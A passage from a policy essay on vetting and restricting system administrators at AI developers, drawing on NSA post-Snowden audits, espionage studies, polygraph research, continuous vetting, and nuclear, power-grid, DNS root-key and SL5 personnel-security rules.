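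Smithberger agreed with all the recommendations, but the auditors considered several of his answers incomplete. His plan for two-stage login did not cover every system and network administrator, and he did not commit to automated monitoring of everyone with privileged access. He also did not explain how the NSA would make managers apply the same standards when approving privileged access.

### The NSA's defence

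Smithberger thought the audit was too harsh because the NSA had made extensive progress in a short time while carrying on with its work, which he called "a good news story". He asked the inspector general to change a sentence reporting that the agency had prioritized action over assessing specific risks. He preferred to describe its approach as tactical and reactive, given how urgent the problem was after June 2013.

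The inspector general agreed that the NSA had been reacting to events but kept the sentence. That was fair. Urgency justified acting without a plan in the summer of 2013, but it doesn't adequately explain why the agency waited until April 2016 to assess the risks to its systems, or why, as officials admitted, it sometimes reported a measure as complete before producing the internal report on it.

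Smithberger also objected that no set of measures can remove all risk from insiders. The inspector general agreed but replied that the NSA could have reduced the risk further. Publicly, the agency said that it operated "one of the most complicated IT environments in the world" and had never stopped improving its controls.

Neither the auditors nor the NSA could say whether Secure the Net had prevented any thefts. The auditors compared what the NSA had promised with what it had done, and a compliance audit can do no more than that. Whether a rack was locked does not show whether anyone stole, or tried to steal, a disk from it. To work out how many thefts the campaign prevented, they would have to estimate how many people would have stolen secrets without it and count the thefts that nobody noticed.

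Individual cases are also inconclusive. In August 2016, the month the auditors finished, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken huge quantities of classified material from the NSA and other agencies over many years. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to nine years in prison. His case is weak evidence about the reforms, because most of his thefts came before them, and Motherboard pointed out that nobody had disclosed whether he was on the lists of privileged users. The case of Laatsch, the DIA insider-threat specialist, is some evidence that monitoring helps, since it didn't stop him from stealing secrets but probably limited him to what he could copy by hand.

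### Privileged users in Army intelligence

Like the NSA, the Army's Intelligence and Security Command struggled to keep track of its privileged users, who help to run the Top Secret network that the intelligence agencies share. In a January 2018 report, the Department of Defense Inspector General recommended that the command check every privileged user, fill in missing records and correct faulty ones. The report also recommended that the command confirm that each person still needed their access and promptly revoke it from those who did not.

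The command agreed and also satisfied the inspector general on some related points, including a policy to settle who would oversee monitoring before the Army's cyber command took over. But when the inspectors returned, they found that the work on individual users had not improved control over them or the records (Department of Defense Inspector General, *Followup to DODIG-2018-068*, 2019). The command then promised quarterly reviews and a new online tool to store the paperwork.

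The records covered training, certification and nomination to privileged roles. They show whether a person is qualified and whether someone approved them, so an error might be only a missing form. But a command that makes such errors may also fail to notice that someone who changed jobs a year ago still has the access from their old job. The inspector general's summary doesn't include a count of such cases.

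Manual lists caused the trouble at the NSA, but the Army failed even with a dedicated tracking system. The Army's failure suggests that record-keeping software is not enough unless someone is responsible for checking the records against real accounts and has the authority to revoke privileges.

### Two-person control after 2016

The NSA inspector general's office began publishing unclassified reports in July 2018. The first criticised the agency for failing to fully implement two-person control in its data centres and equipment rooms, according to The Daily Beast. The finding still appeared in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021), which covered the six months to March 2021, and in the three reports that followed. The last of these, the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), ran to the end of September 2022,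 more than nine years after the NSA started the campaign.

The repeated finding shows that a well-resourced agency had not made two-person control routine at all its sites. It shows little else, because the office used the same words each time and never published how many sites had failed or by how much. A site where one door lacked a sign-in sheet could appear under the same heading as a site with no second person at all. The NSA was also reducing its backlog of open inspection recommendations, which fell from 471 in September 2021 to 351 a year later, though these covered everything from fire safety to training.

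Unlike most safeguards, two-person control takes a second qualified person's time whenever someone needs to enter a room or carry out a sensitive task. The pressure to skip it is probably greatest at small sites and at night, which is also where and when a dishonest administrator would want to be alone. If an AI developer announces a two-person rule, outsiders should ask for evidence that its engineers follow it during urgent repairs.

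Other findings raise doubts about whether anyone was clearly responsible for some systems. After an anonymous complaint, the NSA Office of the Inspector General checked whether ten working systems each had an owner, a security officer and a system administrator. Several lacked at least one of the three (*Semi-Annual Report to Congress*, 2018). If a system has no designated administrator, the people who actually maintain it may not appear on any list of administrators.

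Removable storage also remained a problem. In March 2021 the office judged that the NSA's plan to control it needed further steps. By September 2022 the agency said it had introduced technical and administrative controls and was still improving the process, and the office was testing the agency's work so far.

Records of user activity also had gaps. In early 2022, the NSA Office of the Inspector General disclosed that 11 systems appeared not to have been sending data to the agency's central auditing system over a three-month period. The office found them during a wider evaluation of how the agency's systems send data for auditing. One of the 11 had sent nothing for about 18 months, and around six months of its records no longer existed. That system held data collected under surveillance law, and the office was checking whether the NSA had obeyed that law, not investigating theft. But the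 same records would have been missing from an investigation into a theft from that system.

Congress ordered a broader audit of the NSA's defences against insiders, and the NSA Office of the Inspector General summarised the results in 2021. The agency's security and counterintelligence staff supported 27 activities related to insider threats. The auditors found weaknesses in some of these activities that raised the risk of the NSA failing to spot vulnerable systems or to stop people from carrying classified material in and out. They kept the details secret. That year, the office also listed insider threats among the NSA's most important management challenges.

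### Restricting people or investigating them

Most of the publicly documented reforms restricted or monitored administrators. The NSA reviewed whether people needed their access, required a second proof of identity at login, and tried to record more of what they did. As far as the published documents show, it did not reopen anyone's background investigation because they had root access.

Some of the reforms may have included deeper investigations of administrators. The audit did not cover 33 of the 40 measures in Secure the Net, and the government has redacted their descriptions. Some of the 33 belonged to the group on oversight of staff, so they could include such investigations. The users who had to reapply for their rights in 2013 sent their requests partly to the NSA's security and counterintelligence directorate, which could have checked their files before agreeing. The deputy chief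 information officer also spoke of "vetting" data transfer agents. For both the users and the agents, though, the public version mentions only that people explained why they needed access, and an applicant with a good reason to hold root access may still plan to abuse it.

The insider-threat programmes under Executive Order 13587 come closer to vetting, because they combine monitoring with what the agency knows about a person's finances, conduct and contacts. The government also moved from periodic reinvestigation to continuous vetting during these years. Both changes apply to people with clearances in general, without requiring a deeper inquiry into administrators than into their colleagues.

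The NSA may have seen little to gain from investigating its administrators again. They already held Top Secret clearances, and Snowden had passed two background investigations and a polygraph. An AI developer's administrators may have been through only an employer's check, so a first government investigation would reveal much more about them than a third would have revealed about Snowden. The audits therefore do not show whether vetting would work better than restrictions at an AI developer. They do weaken the case for relying on restrictions alone, because the NSA had a strong reason to restrict its administrators and was still struggling to do so years later.

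## How well vetting identifies people who will betray trust

Since restrictions on administrators have proved slow and incomplete even at the NSA, a developer may also want some assurance about the people it gives access to. Investigators can often establish whether applicants are who they claim to be, or whether they owe more than they can repay, but nobody has shown that investigators can predict which of two solvent, law-abiding engineers will steal something years later.

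Vetting might help by turning away people who already work for a foreign government and by uncovering debts or foreign ties that someone could exploit. It may also deter dishonest applicants, and it gives the people it approves a legal duty to report certain things about themselves. Repeated checks can reveal that a person has changed.

### When spies decide to spy

Vetting before hiring is most likely to catch people who already intend to betray their employer, but few known American spies fit that description. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) used public sources to study 150 people and concluded that very few had applied for access to secrets intending to spy, and that most decided to spy later, as their circumstances changed.

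The study does not give exact numbers for how many people decided to spy before they were cleared and how many decided afterward. It names three who were already spying when the government cleared them, which is 2 percent of the sample and should be read as a minimum. One of them, James Clark, had been spying for about ten years when he applied for a clearance in 1986. He lied about two decades of involvement with radical and Communist groups, received a Secret clearance, and had it reaffirmed in 1992.

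Another case came to light too late to be included in that count. Herbig's later study describes how Cuban intelligence recruited a graduate student, Marta Rita Velazquez, who recruited her friend Ana Montes. In 1985 the two women travelled to Cuba on false passports for training that included practice polygraphs. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba and passed secrets to Havana until her arrest in 2001.

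The low count could partly reflect successful vetting, since an agent whom investigators turn away never gets the chance to spy. Glenn Shriver, for example, took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and applied for a job at the CIA. The FBI arrested him in 2010 before he could start. The government has not fully explained how it found out about him, so it is unclear whether vetting caught him.

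Herbig and Wiskoff found that a quarter of spies had no clearance when they began spying, and Herbig found that the share had risen to 43 percent among those who started after 1990. Some worked through a partner who had access, some sold what they remembered from an old job, and others passed on unclassified material. An AI developer that vetted only its current administrators would similarly miss those who had left but still knew about its defences.

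Herbig and Wiskoff wanted the government to shift resources from first clearances to later checks, partly because the most damaging spies had usually held trusted positions for years. This is sensible, but the old reinvestigations had a poor record too. Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant, kept his Top Secret clearance after a reinvestigation in 1978, although he had been spying for three years, had unexplained money and often worked late alone in the vault. James Hall, an Army warrant officer with a lavish lifestyle, passed two reinvestigations while selling documents to Soviet and East German intelligence.

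### Debts, foreign ties and other warning signs

Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 percent of the known spies in their sample had at least one problem that would worry an adjudicator. Foreign relatives or other foreign ties were the most common, at 44 percent, followed by debts that made the person willing to sell secrets, at 39 percent. About 27 percent drank heavily, and the same share used illegal drugs. Only 7 percent had committed crimes against people or property, so a criminal-record check alone would have missed nearly all of the spies.

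These figures support vetting less strongly than they seem to, because Herbig and Wiskoff could not tell how common the problems were among cleared people who never spied. The counts of offenders by job have the same gap. Journalists also look into a spy's drinking and debts after the arrest, but not into those of loyal colleagues. A fair test would follow people with and without such problems for years and count how many in each group betrayed trust. Even that would miss the people with the worst records, because adjudicators would have turned them away.

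*Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) found that many of the 117 spies it covered had broken the government's security criteria. It also describes a 1988 Air Force study of 23 spies, which concluded that no characteristics reliably identified a potential spy. *Why Spy?* (2017), an article in the CIA's journal on the psychology of espionage, raises the related problem of false positives, people who fit the profile but never do anything wrong.

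False positives are numerous because spying is rare. The number of active spies, counting Americans now known to have spied or tried to spy, peaked at 35 in 1985, when the Defense Department alone had 4.3 million clearance holders. That is roughly one spy for every 120,000 people. Taylor and Snow's *Cold War Spies* similarly estimates that fewer than one in 100,000 people with classified access commit treason. Counting undiscovered spies would raise the rate, but false positives would probably still be numerous.

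Even a real warning sign, such as debt, may be weak evidence about any one person. If 10 percent of cleared staff have serious debts, compared with 39 percent of spies, an indebted employee would be about four times as likely as the average employee to be a spy, but only about 1 in 30,000 indebted employees would be one.

Foreign intelligence services had recruited about two-fifths of the spies who had foreign ties and only 6 percent of the others. Because this compares spies only with other spies, it helps to explain how they were recruited but does not show how many people with foreign ties become spies. Naturalised citizens made up 17 percent of the sample, over four times their share of the US population in 2000. This is one of the few comparisons with the general population, but the relevant baseline would be their share of the cleared workforce, which Herbig and Wiskoff do not give.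 At an AI developer with large numbers of foreign-born engineers, treating foreign ties as disqualifying would exclude many loyal people.

Vetting can sometimes stop a spy without identifying him as one. David Boone, an Army codebreaker, volunteered to work for the Soviet Union in 1988. Two years later a reinvestigation found his debts, and the Army removed his access because of them. Nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998. This is probably the best argument for checking debts, since the check does not depend on anyone predicting treason.

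### The polygraph

Agencies that want to ask people directly about disloyalty often use a polygraph, which records bodily responses such as breathing and sweating during questioning. The fullest review of the research, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), described the evidence as "scanty and scientifically weak".

Screening staff is harder than questioning a suspect. A detective can ask about a particular theft, but an examiner screening employees has to ask something general, such as whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. The National Research Council pointed out that honest people may not know whether some half-remembered conversation counts, so they may believe they are lying when they are telling the truth.

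The council gave the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed that the test was more accurate than the research justified. If examiners set the threshold low enough to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees would also fail. Raising it until only about 40 loyal employees failed would let eight of the ten spies pass. An agency that chose the low threshold would have to damage hundreds of careers or pay for a long investigation of everyone who failed.

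Real spies have passed polygraphs, including Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who passed two while he was selling the names of Soviet agents to Moscow. Supporters of the test reply that it leads some people to confess and frightens others away, which could make it useful even if it cannot detect lies. That may be so, but a test that relies on its reputation will work least well on someone like Montes, whose handlers had let her practise.

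The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar updated the review in 2019 and concluded that the quality of polygraph research had changed little and that the earlier findings still stood. The Department of Energy, whose polygraph programme had prompted the review, issued a rule in 2006 that ended screening tests without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Intelligence agencies still use such tests, but an AI developer, or a government programme that vets its administrators, would have little reason to do the same.

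### Deterrence and the duty to report

There is very little evidence that vetting deters dishonest applicants, because nobody can count the spies who decided not to apply. There is better reason to think that it deters honest applicants, since the Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government work because of the vetting process.

The prospect of being checked can do harm. In 1984 Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aircraft maker Northrop, was deep in debt after his marriage failed. His five-yearly reinvestigation was approaching, and he feared losing his clearance and then his job. He tried to raise the money by selling secrets about stealth aircraft to the Soviets, and the FBI caught him. He might not have tried to sell secrets if he could have admitted his debts without risking his job.

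Vetting also creates a duty to report, which ordinary employment contracts rarely do. Cleared people must disclose certain foreign contacts and travel, and Jones notes in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* that automated checks have not replaced this obligation. Security staff get an early warning when an employee reports an approach from a stranger. If an employee lies about a contact to hide espionage, the lie may be easier to prove than the espionage itself.

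Still, the duty to disclose depends on the honesty of the person it is supposed to control. Benjamin Bishop, a cyber-defence specialist working for the US military in Hawaii, was having an affair with a Chinese graduate student and giving her classified information. He listed her on his disclosure forms under a masculine version of her name. I have found no published estimate of how often such forms expose a lie.

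### What continuous vetting has found

The strongest recent evidence is about how quickly vetting finds problems. About 4.18 million federal employees and contractors are under continuous vetting, according to DCSA's *Mission Fact Sheet Personnel Vetting* (2025). DCSA estimates that problems now surface an average of three years sooner than under the old system for high-risk positions, and seven years sooner for moderate-risk positions.

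Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) describes a case in which automated checks found that a clearance holder was wanted for attempted murder and assault. The holder's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away.

The three-year gain from changing the timetable is plausible because an arrest at a random point in a six-year cycle comes, on average, three years before the next scheduled investigation. The estimate shows that the government learns of recorded events sooner, but not how many betrayals this prevented.

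The Performance Accountability Council reports that continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a developer with 200 administrators would receive about nine a year. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* explains that staff first check whether an alert is valid and worth pursuing. The person may then get help with the problem, or have their clearance suspended or revoked. The council does not publish how many of the people flagged were spies or thieves.

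The volume of alerts has been hard to manage. Czyz (2026) told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that alerts needing review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 by the spring of 2025. Jones measured the bars on an official chart and estimates that alerts peaked near 125,000 that summer before falling to around 50,000 a quarter. The Performance Accountability Council has not explained the drop. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows that the number of alerts awaiting a follow-up investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026.

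ExecutiveGov reports that unresolved alerts have kept some contractor staff from moving to new jobs or programmes. The council itself rates the reform's progress on managing risk as "Poor", because planned improvements to continuous vetting are late. Official figures in this area deserve some caution, since GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it reviewed for fiscal year 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete.

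The end of routine reinvestigations meant the end of routine interviews with people who knew Top Secret clearance holders, a further loss that the figures do not reflect. Interviewing a colleague is more likely than checking a database to reveal that someone has come to hate their employer.

In 1983 Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin, told his supervisors that he no longer wanted his job and that they should take away his clearance, a warning at least as clear as any record check could have given. They sent him to counselling but left his access in place, and he spied for East Germany for years.

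### A worked example

The arithmetic of rare events applies to any form of vetting. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 of 1,000 applicants for administrator jobs would betray the developer. Suppose also that vetting catches half of the people who would betray it and wrongly rejects 5 percent of everyone else.

| | Would betray | Would not betray | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1 | 50 | 51 |
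| Accepted | 1 | 948 | 949 |
| Total | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |

Of the 51 people rejected, 50 would have been good employees. The government also approves one person who will betray trust, and that person gets the job. The assumption that vetting catches half of betrayers is also generous, given the record of reinvestigations. At the rate of known espionage in 1985, vetting would wrongly reject about 12,000 people for each spy it caught.

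A larger share of rejections would be correct in a riskier group. If 10 of the 1,000 would betray the developer, the same vetting would catch 5 and wrongly reject about 50, so roughly one rejection in eleven would be correct. This would be a good reason to start with administrators if they were more likely than other staff to offend, but the counts of past insiders do not establish that they are more likely to steal. Administrators' greater access makes a betrayal more damaging but no easier to predict.

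Now suppose the aim is to find false identities, and 2 of the 1,000 applicants are using one. The first check flags both, along with 50 honest applicants whose records contain a gap or a misspelt name. The honest applicants can resolve the doubt by appearing in person with their documents or by naming an old colleague who recognises them. Most of them are delayed by a few days, and none needs to lose the job. Honest applicants flagged as likely to betray trust have no similar way to clear themselves, because they cannot prove what they will do in four years' time.

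Employers' own checks identify people who will betray trust less reliably than they appear to. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who was posing as an American software engineer. He passed four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because it covered the history of the real American whose identity he had stolen and didn't test whether he was that person. A government investigator who met the applicant and then spoke to people who had known the real American would have had a much better chance of catching him.

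Vetting is most dependable at finding impostors. But Snowden, Teixeira, Lemma, Schulte, Laatsch, Alzabarah and Rhyne all worked under their own names, so an identity check would not have stopped any of them.

### Whether an inaccurate filter is worth paying for

Defenders of vetting can accept nearly all of this, because they see vetting as one layer of security among several, and a layer can be worthwhile without catching most offenders. In the first example, vetting lowers the risk that a new administrator is a betrayer from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 950. If monitoring then caught half of those who got through, and its failures were unrelated to those of vetting, about a quarter of the original risk would remain.

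Whether vetting is worth the money depends mainly on how much damage a betrayal would do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each investigation costs $5,000 and each good engineer wrongly turned away costs the developer $100,000 in recruitment and delay. Vetting 1,000 people would cost about $10 million, half for investigations and half for the 50 lost engineers. It would pay for itself if it stopped one betrayal that would have cost more than that, as the theft of a frontier model easily could.

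This is a good reply to the objection that a high rate of false positives makes vetting pointless. It is less useful for deciding what to do first, because the same $10 million might prevent more harm if spent on two-person control. The calculation also leaves out alternatives to rejection. A developer could hire the doubtful 51 into jobs without root access for a year or two, which would cost far less than losing them. Herbig and Wiskoff add a more modest benefit, that people who pass such screening tend to be reliable employees.

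### Why administrators are a special case

The layers are most valuable when they fail for different reasons. An administrator may be able to delete a log or avoid a monitoring system, but cannot edit the records of a bank, a court or a border agency. Checks on life outside work are therefore more useful for someone who can control the evidence at work than for a researcher whose every download is logged. This is the best argument from the evidence on vetting for giving administrators priority.

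Those outside records are most likely to expose someone who spies for money. Herbig found that motive in 45 percent of spies who began in the 1980s but only 28 percent of those who began later. In the later group, 68 percent received no payment, so there was no unexplained income for a bank to notice. Even in the older sample, only 18 percent of spies were known to have spent more than their salaries could explain.

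Travel records have similar gaps. Alzabarah met his Saudi contact in Washington, and border records would not show a domestic flight from California. Laatsch's anger at the government and Schulte's quarrel with a colleague would not have appeared in a financial or criminal database. Their coworkers had a better chance of noticing, so a vetting programme for administrators would need to keep asking coworkers after the first approval.

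## Rules elsewhere that vet people for their privileges

At US nuclear plants, everyone with unescorted access must report worrying behaviour by colleagues, and supervisors must review each person every year. Federal agencies, electricity companies and the operator of an important internet key also vet people based on the damage they could do, even if those people never see classified information.

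Several of these schemes place computer administrators among the most sensitive staff, usually alongside guards, plant operators, managers and others. They are a good precedent for including administrators in the first group a government vets, but a weaker one for vetting administrators before everyone else.

### How the US government grades its own jobs

Just Security would extend the Position Designation System, a government method of grading jobs, to AI developers. An agency uses a job's duties to judge how much the holder's misconduct could damage the government's work, and whether and how badly the holder could materially harm national security. According to the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, these judgments determine the level of investigation the job requires. A database administrator who never sees a classified document may therefore need the same investigation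 as an applicant for a Top Secret clearance.

Agencies can apply the system to contractors too. Under the *Reclamation Manual* (2015), security officers at the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many federal dams, advise managers on grading contract positions. ClearanceJobs (2024) lists guidance that extends continuous vetting to public-trust posts with no national-security role.

The grading depends on the judgement of the people who do it. GAO reported in 2012 that OPM, the government's personnel agency, had regraded 39 positions at one part of the Defense Department and disagreed with the original grade for 26 of them. If trained officials differ that often about established government jobs, an AI developer grading its own new jobs would probably need someone to check the results.

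The Defense Department's general regulation, *Personnel Security Investigative Requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, sorts civilian jobs into three levels of sensitivity and warns against calling a job sensitive unless it meets the criteria. The department also developed a more specific scheme for people who work on computers. Its three categories, now usually called IT-I, IT-II and IT-III, cover contractors as well as the department's own staff.

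IT-I is for people who run a computer security programme, design a major system, or could do grave damage while operating or maintaining one. They need the same depth of investigation as for a Top Secret clearance, which the department traditionally repeated every five years. IT-II is for people who do similar work under the technical review of someone in IT-I, and they get a lighter investigation. Everyone else who works with the department's computers is in IT-III.

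This is the closest official precedent for vetting administrators by their privileges. A cluster engineer who can copy a model's weights without anyone else's approval would belong in IT-I, the top category, but might belong in IT-II, the second, if a well-vetted colleague has to approve the copy. A developer could therefore have fewer people who need the deepest vetting if it introduced two-person control, provided that the second person really checks.

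### Nuclear material and nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, has a rule based on what a person could do. It required operators holding certain nuclear material to list every job in which someone could steal the material or commit dangerous sabotage. The version reproduced by FindLaw covers people who could do this alone, with help from someone who lacks the highest authorisation, or by ordering or coercing somebody else. If the rule applied to AI developers, the last condition would cover a manager who has no root access but could tell an engineer to copy the weights.

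A separate rule covers nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it tightened access after the attacks of September 2001, first through advisories and orders. The background section of its 2009 security rule lists more thorough background investigations among the changes (Federal Register, 2009).

The Code of Federal Regulations' current *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* applies to anyone who may enter a plant's protected areas without an escort. It also covers anyone whose duties let them take electronic actions, on site or remotely, that could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness. A network engineer with such duties is covered even if they never visit the plant.

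The plant's operator, usually a private company, arranges the checks and decides whether to grant access. It must confirm the person's identity, use fingerprints to check for a criminal record, examine their full credit history and question employers from the past three years. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist must also assess them. References cannot come from close relatives or members of the same household, so Snowden's mother would not have qualified. An official must evaluate all of this before the person gets unescorted access.

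Vetting continues after approval. Staff must pass an examination on recognising dangerous behaviour and take a refresher about once a year. When someone reports a colleague, an official must reassess that colleague's access and, if there is reason to doubt the person, suspend or end it during the inquiry. In Teixeira's unit, by contrast, some members deliberately withheld part of what they knew.

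The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years for most staff, and every three years for a smaller group, often known as the critical group. Members of the critical group also have a clinical interview before they start and a new psychological assessment every five years. Under the rule, the critical group includes "plant network systems administrators" and IT staff who secure the plant's networks, along with security managers, armed guards, reactor operators, people who search for weapons and explosives, and those who approve other people's access.

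The nuclear rule puts administrators in a critical group that also includes other roles. Everyone with access must pass a fairly demanding check, and the critical group must pass a slightly more demanding one. An AI developer that vetted its administrators deeply but gave researchers only an ordinary employment check would be taking quite a different approach.

Contractors need the same approval as employees. A contractor may carry out the checks, but only the operator can grant access. About once a year, the operator must audit any checks done off site. Plants also share their findings, so a person refused at one plant cannot simply start work at another, whereas AI developers have no such arrangement.

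Evidence that the nuclear checks prevent sabotage is hard to find. The rule requires an audit of each programme about every two years, but the audits test whether programmes comply with it, as the inspector general's audit of the NSA did. Sharif Mobley passed the checks and worked as a labourer for contractors at nuclear plants in the New Jersey area between 2002 and 2008. Authorities in Yemen arrested him in 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. No evidence emerged that he had harmed a plant, and he may have become dangerous only after leaving.

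In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed revising its security regulations to reduce the burden on operators. *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) says the new framework would replace prescriptive requirements with performance goals. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that plant owners would use this freedom to save money and weaken their defences. The rule's fixed list of critical jobs is a prescriptive requirement, so it may be changed or dropped.

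### The power grid

Electricity companies in the United States follow a lighter rule, CIP-004, written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation and enforceable with fines. It applies to people who can log in to the more important control systems or physically reach them without an escort. The company must confirm each person's identity, check seven years of criminal history, and repeat this at least every seven years. Contractors and suppliers' staff need the same check.

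CIP-004 requires no credit check, interview or psychological assessment, and each company sets its own criteria for judging a criminal record. It also requires no stricter check for administrators, so a person who controls every account on the system can pass the same check as an operator with a limited login.

The stricter parts of CIP-004 concern removing access. When someone leaves, the company must end their remote access and their access to sensitive areas within 24 hours. Every quarter, it must also check the people who have access against its record of those authorised. These measures would have been useful against the many saboteurs in Keeney and colleagues' sample who attacked after leaving their employer, and they cost much less than investigating people.

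### The internet's root signing key

The Domain Name System is the internet's address book. Digital signatures let a computer check that an answer from it is genuine, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root signing key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, looks after this key. Like a model's weights, the key is a secret file that a private organisation holds and that would be very damaging to lose.

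Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) vets everyone who has access to, or control over, the operations of the root zone key signing key (KSK). Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) calls these people "Trusted Persons" and lists system administrators first. It also lists people who hold the means to activate or recover the key, those who control the safes, and the witnesses who watch the key in use. PTI runs the same checks on all of them, covering criminal history, finances and professional references, and repeats the checks at least every five years. Unless circumstances are exceptional, it must consider rejecting anyone who has ever been convicted of a computer crime or who shows a pattern of serious debt in the past five years.

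Contractors in these roles must meet the same standard. Those who have not passed can enter the secure facilities only if a trusted person supervises them throughout. Some countries restrict background checks, so where the usual records are lacking, PTI can ask for professional references in addition to the declaration that every candidate signs. AI developers with foreign staff face the same difficulty, and PTI's approach is practical but easier to cheat.

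The policy also warns that neglecting personnel security would undermine multi-person control, which fails if the people involved conspire. This weakens the case for using two-person control in place of vetting. The Defense Department's categories are consistent with the warning, because someone in IT-II gets a lighter investigation only if their reviewer has had the deeper one.

No theft of the root key is known. Vetting may have helped prevent one, but PTI also keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices inside safes and needs several people to use it, so nobody can tell how much the background checks contribute.

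### The five levels in the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard is the closest thing to such a scheme for AI developers. It is voluntary, and its March 2026 draft is still labeled preliminary. Thiergart and colleagues list senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic among the contributors, but caution that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

A developer following the draft would give every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the most important models and to "security-critical infrastructure". It would review the levels every year and whenever a job changed significantly. Ordinary corporate staff would be at SenL-1, and "weight custodians", who handle the model weights in tightly separated roles, would be at SenL-5. At least one custodian would have to take part in any operation on the weights that needs two people's approval.

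Everyone would complete a private form modelled on the SF-86. The developer would check the answers against sources a private company can lawfully use, and would interview SenL-4 and SenL-5 staff and their references. Staff from SenL-3 upwards would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those from SenL-4 upwards would also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 would also accept restrictions that last after they leave.

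The developer would repeat the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Both intervals are much shorter than a nuclear plant's, but the difference between them is small. A developer with 1,000 people at SenL-1 and 50 at SenL-5 would carry out about 670 repeat screenings a year at SenL-1 and 46 at SenL-5. The SenL-1 checks are shallower, but a developer with a small vetting team might do better to run them less often and use the time for interviews.

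### Where administrators would fall

The draft describes only the two ends of the scale and leaves the detailed definitions to a companion document, the SenL Framework. The draft's rules about access still make it possible to place the main jobs roughly on the scale.

| Job | Likely level | What the draft leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster administrator | SenL-5, or SenL-4 with an escort | Whether someone who maintains the machines but cannot decrypt the weights is a custodian |
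| Site-reliability engineer | SenL-4 or SenL-5 on the protected network, lower on public services | What happens to an engineer who is on call for both |
| Security analyst | Anywhere from SenL-3 to SenL-5 | How power over monitoring compares with access to weights |

The cluster administrator is the easiest role to assign to a level. The machines holding the weights are in "Red Zones", secure areas that only SenL-5 staff may enter unescorted and where at least two authorised people must be present at all times. An administrator at SenL-4 could work there only while continuously watched by a SenL-5 colleague, so most developers would surely find it simpler to raise the administrator to SenL-5. Staffing would still be demanding, because keeping two people in one facility around the clock takes at least nine people working 40 hours a week.

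For a site-reliability engineer, the level depends on which systems they keep running. The protected network has no outside connections, so it cannot serve the public. An engineer who looks after a public product would therefore work outside that network and might never touch the most sensitive models. One who keeps internal training running would be in much the same position as the cluster administrator.

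The security analyst's level is harder to determine. Access to infrastructure counts towards the level, but the top level is based mainly on custody of the weights, and an analyst who can switch off the monitoring might never open a weights file. If the companion definitions put that analyst at SenL-3, the developer would not interview one of the people best able to help a thief. The nuclear rule avoids this problem by naming both the network administrators and the IT staff who secure the network.

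A larger problem with the draft is that Red Zones include every place from which people can use the protected network, possibly an office in San Francisco. Read literally, the draft would require a researcher at a desk in that office to have either SenL-5 or a permanent escort. SenL-5 is meant for a few custodians, but it would then cover much of the technical staff and no longer help a developer decide whom to vet most deeply.

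### Whether private vetting can be enough

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting is strong enough for SL5. There are good reasons to doubt it, starting with the fact that a company cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's name. An applicant who lies on an employer's copy of the government's form would also normally lose only the job, whereas lying on the government's own form can be a crime.

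They also leave open how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent standard, and how far a developer can monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws. They name California as one such state, and several of the largest AI developers are based there.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* changed emphasis in an update dated June 2026 and now describes two paths. In the first, a formal partnership, the government investigates staff and decides whether to approve them. The task force thinks this gives the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. In the second, a developer uses the five levels itself, ideally with information from the government. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still labels the update version 0.1, so its wording may be provisional.

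The revised text describes vetting for the top levels as an active area of research and calls for it to be proportionate to a person's unescorted access to the enclaves that hold the weights. That criterion is narrower than access to any Red Zone and would solve the problem of the researcher at a desk. But the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, from the same update, keeps the old rule that unescorted entry to a Red Zone requires SenL-5, and still lists the adequacy of private vetting as an open question.

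The nuclear rule partly addresses the doubts about private vetting. Plant operators make the decisions, but the law requires the checks, gives operators access to federal criminal records and makes plants share information about people they refuse. An AI developer that voluntarily copied the nuclear checks would have much less information about the people it vets. Whether the government could give developers similar help is a separate legal question.

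### How well the comparison holds

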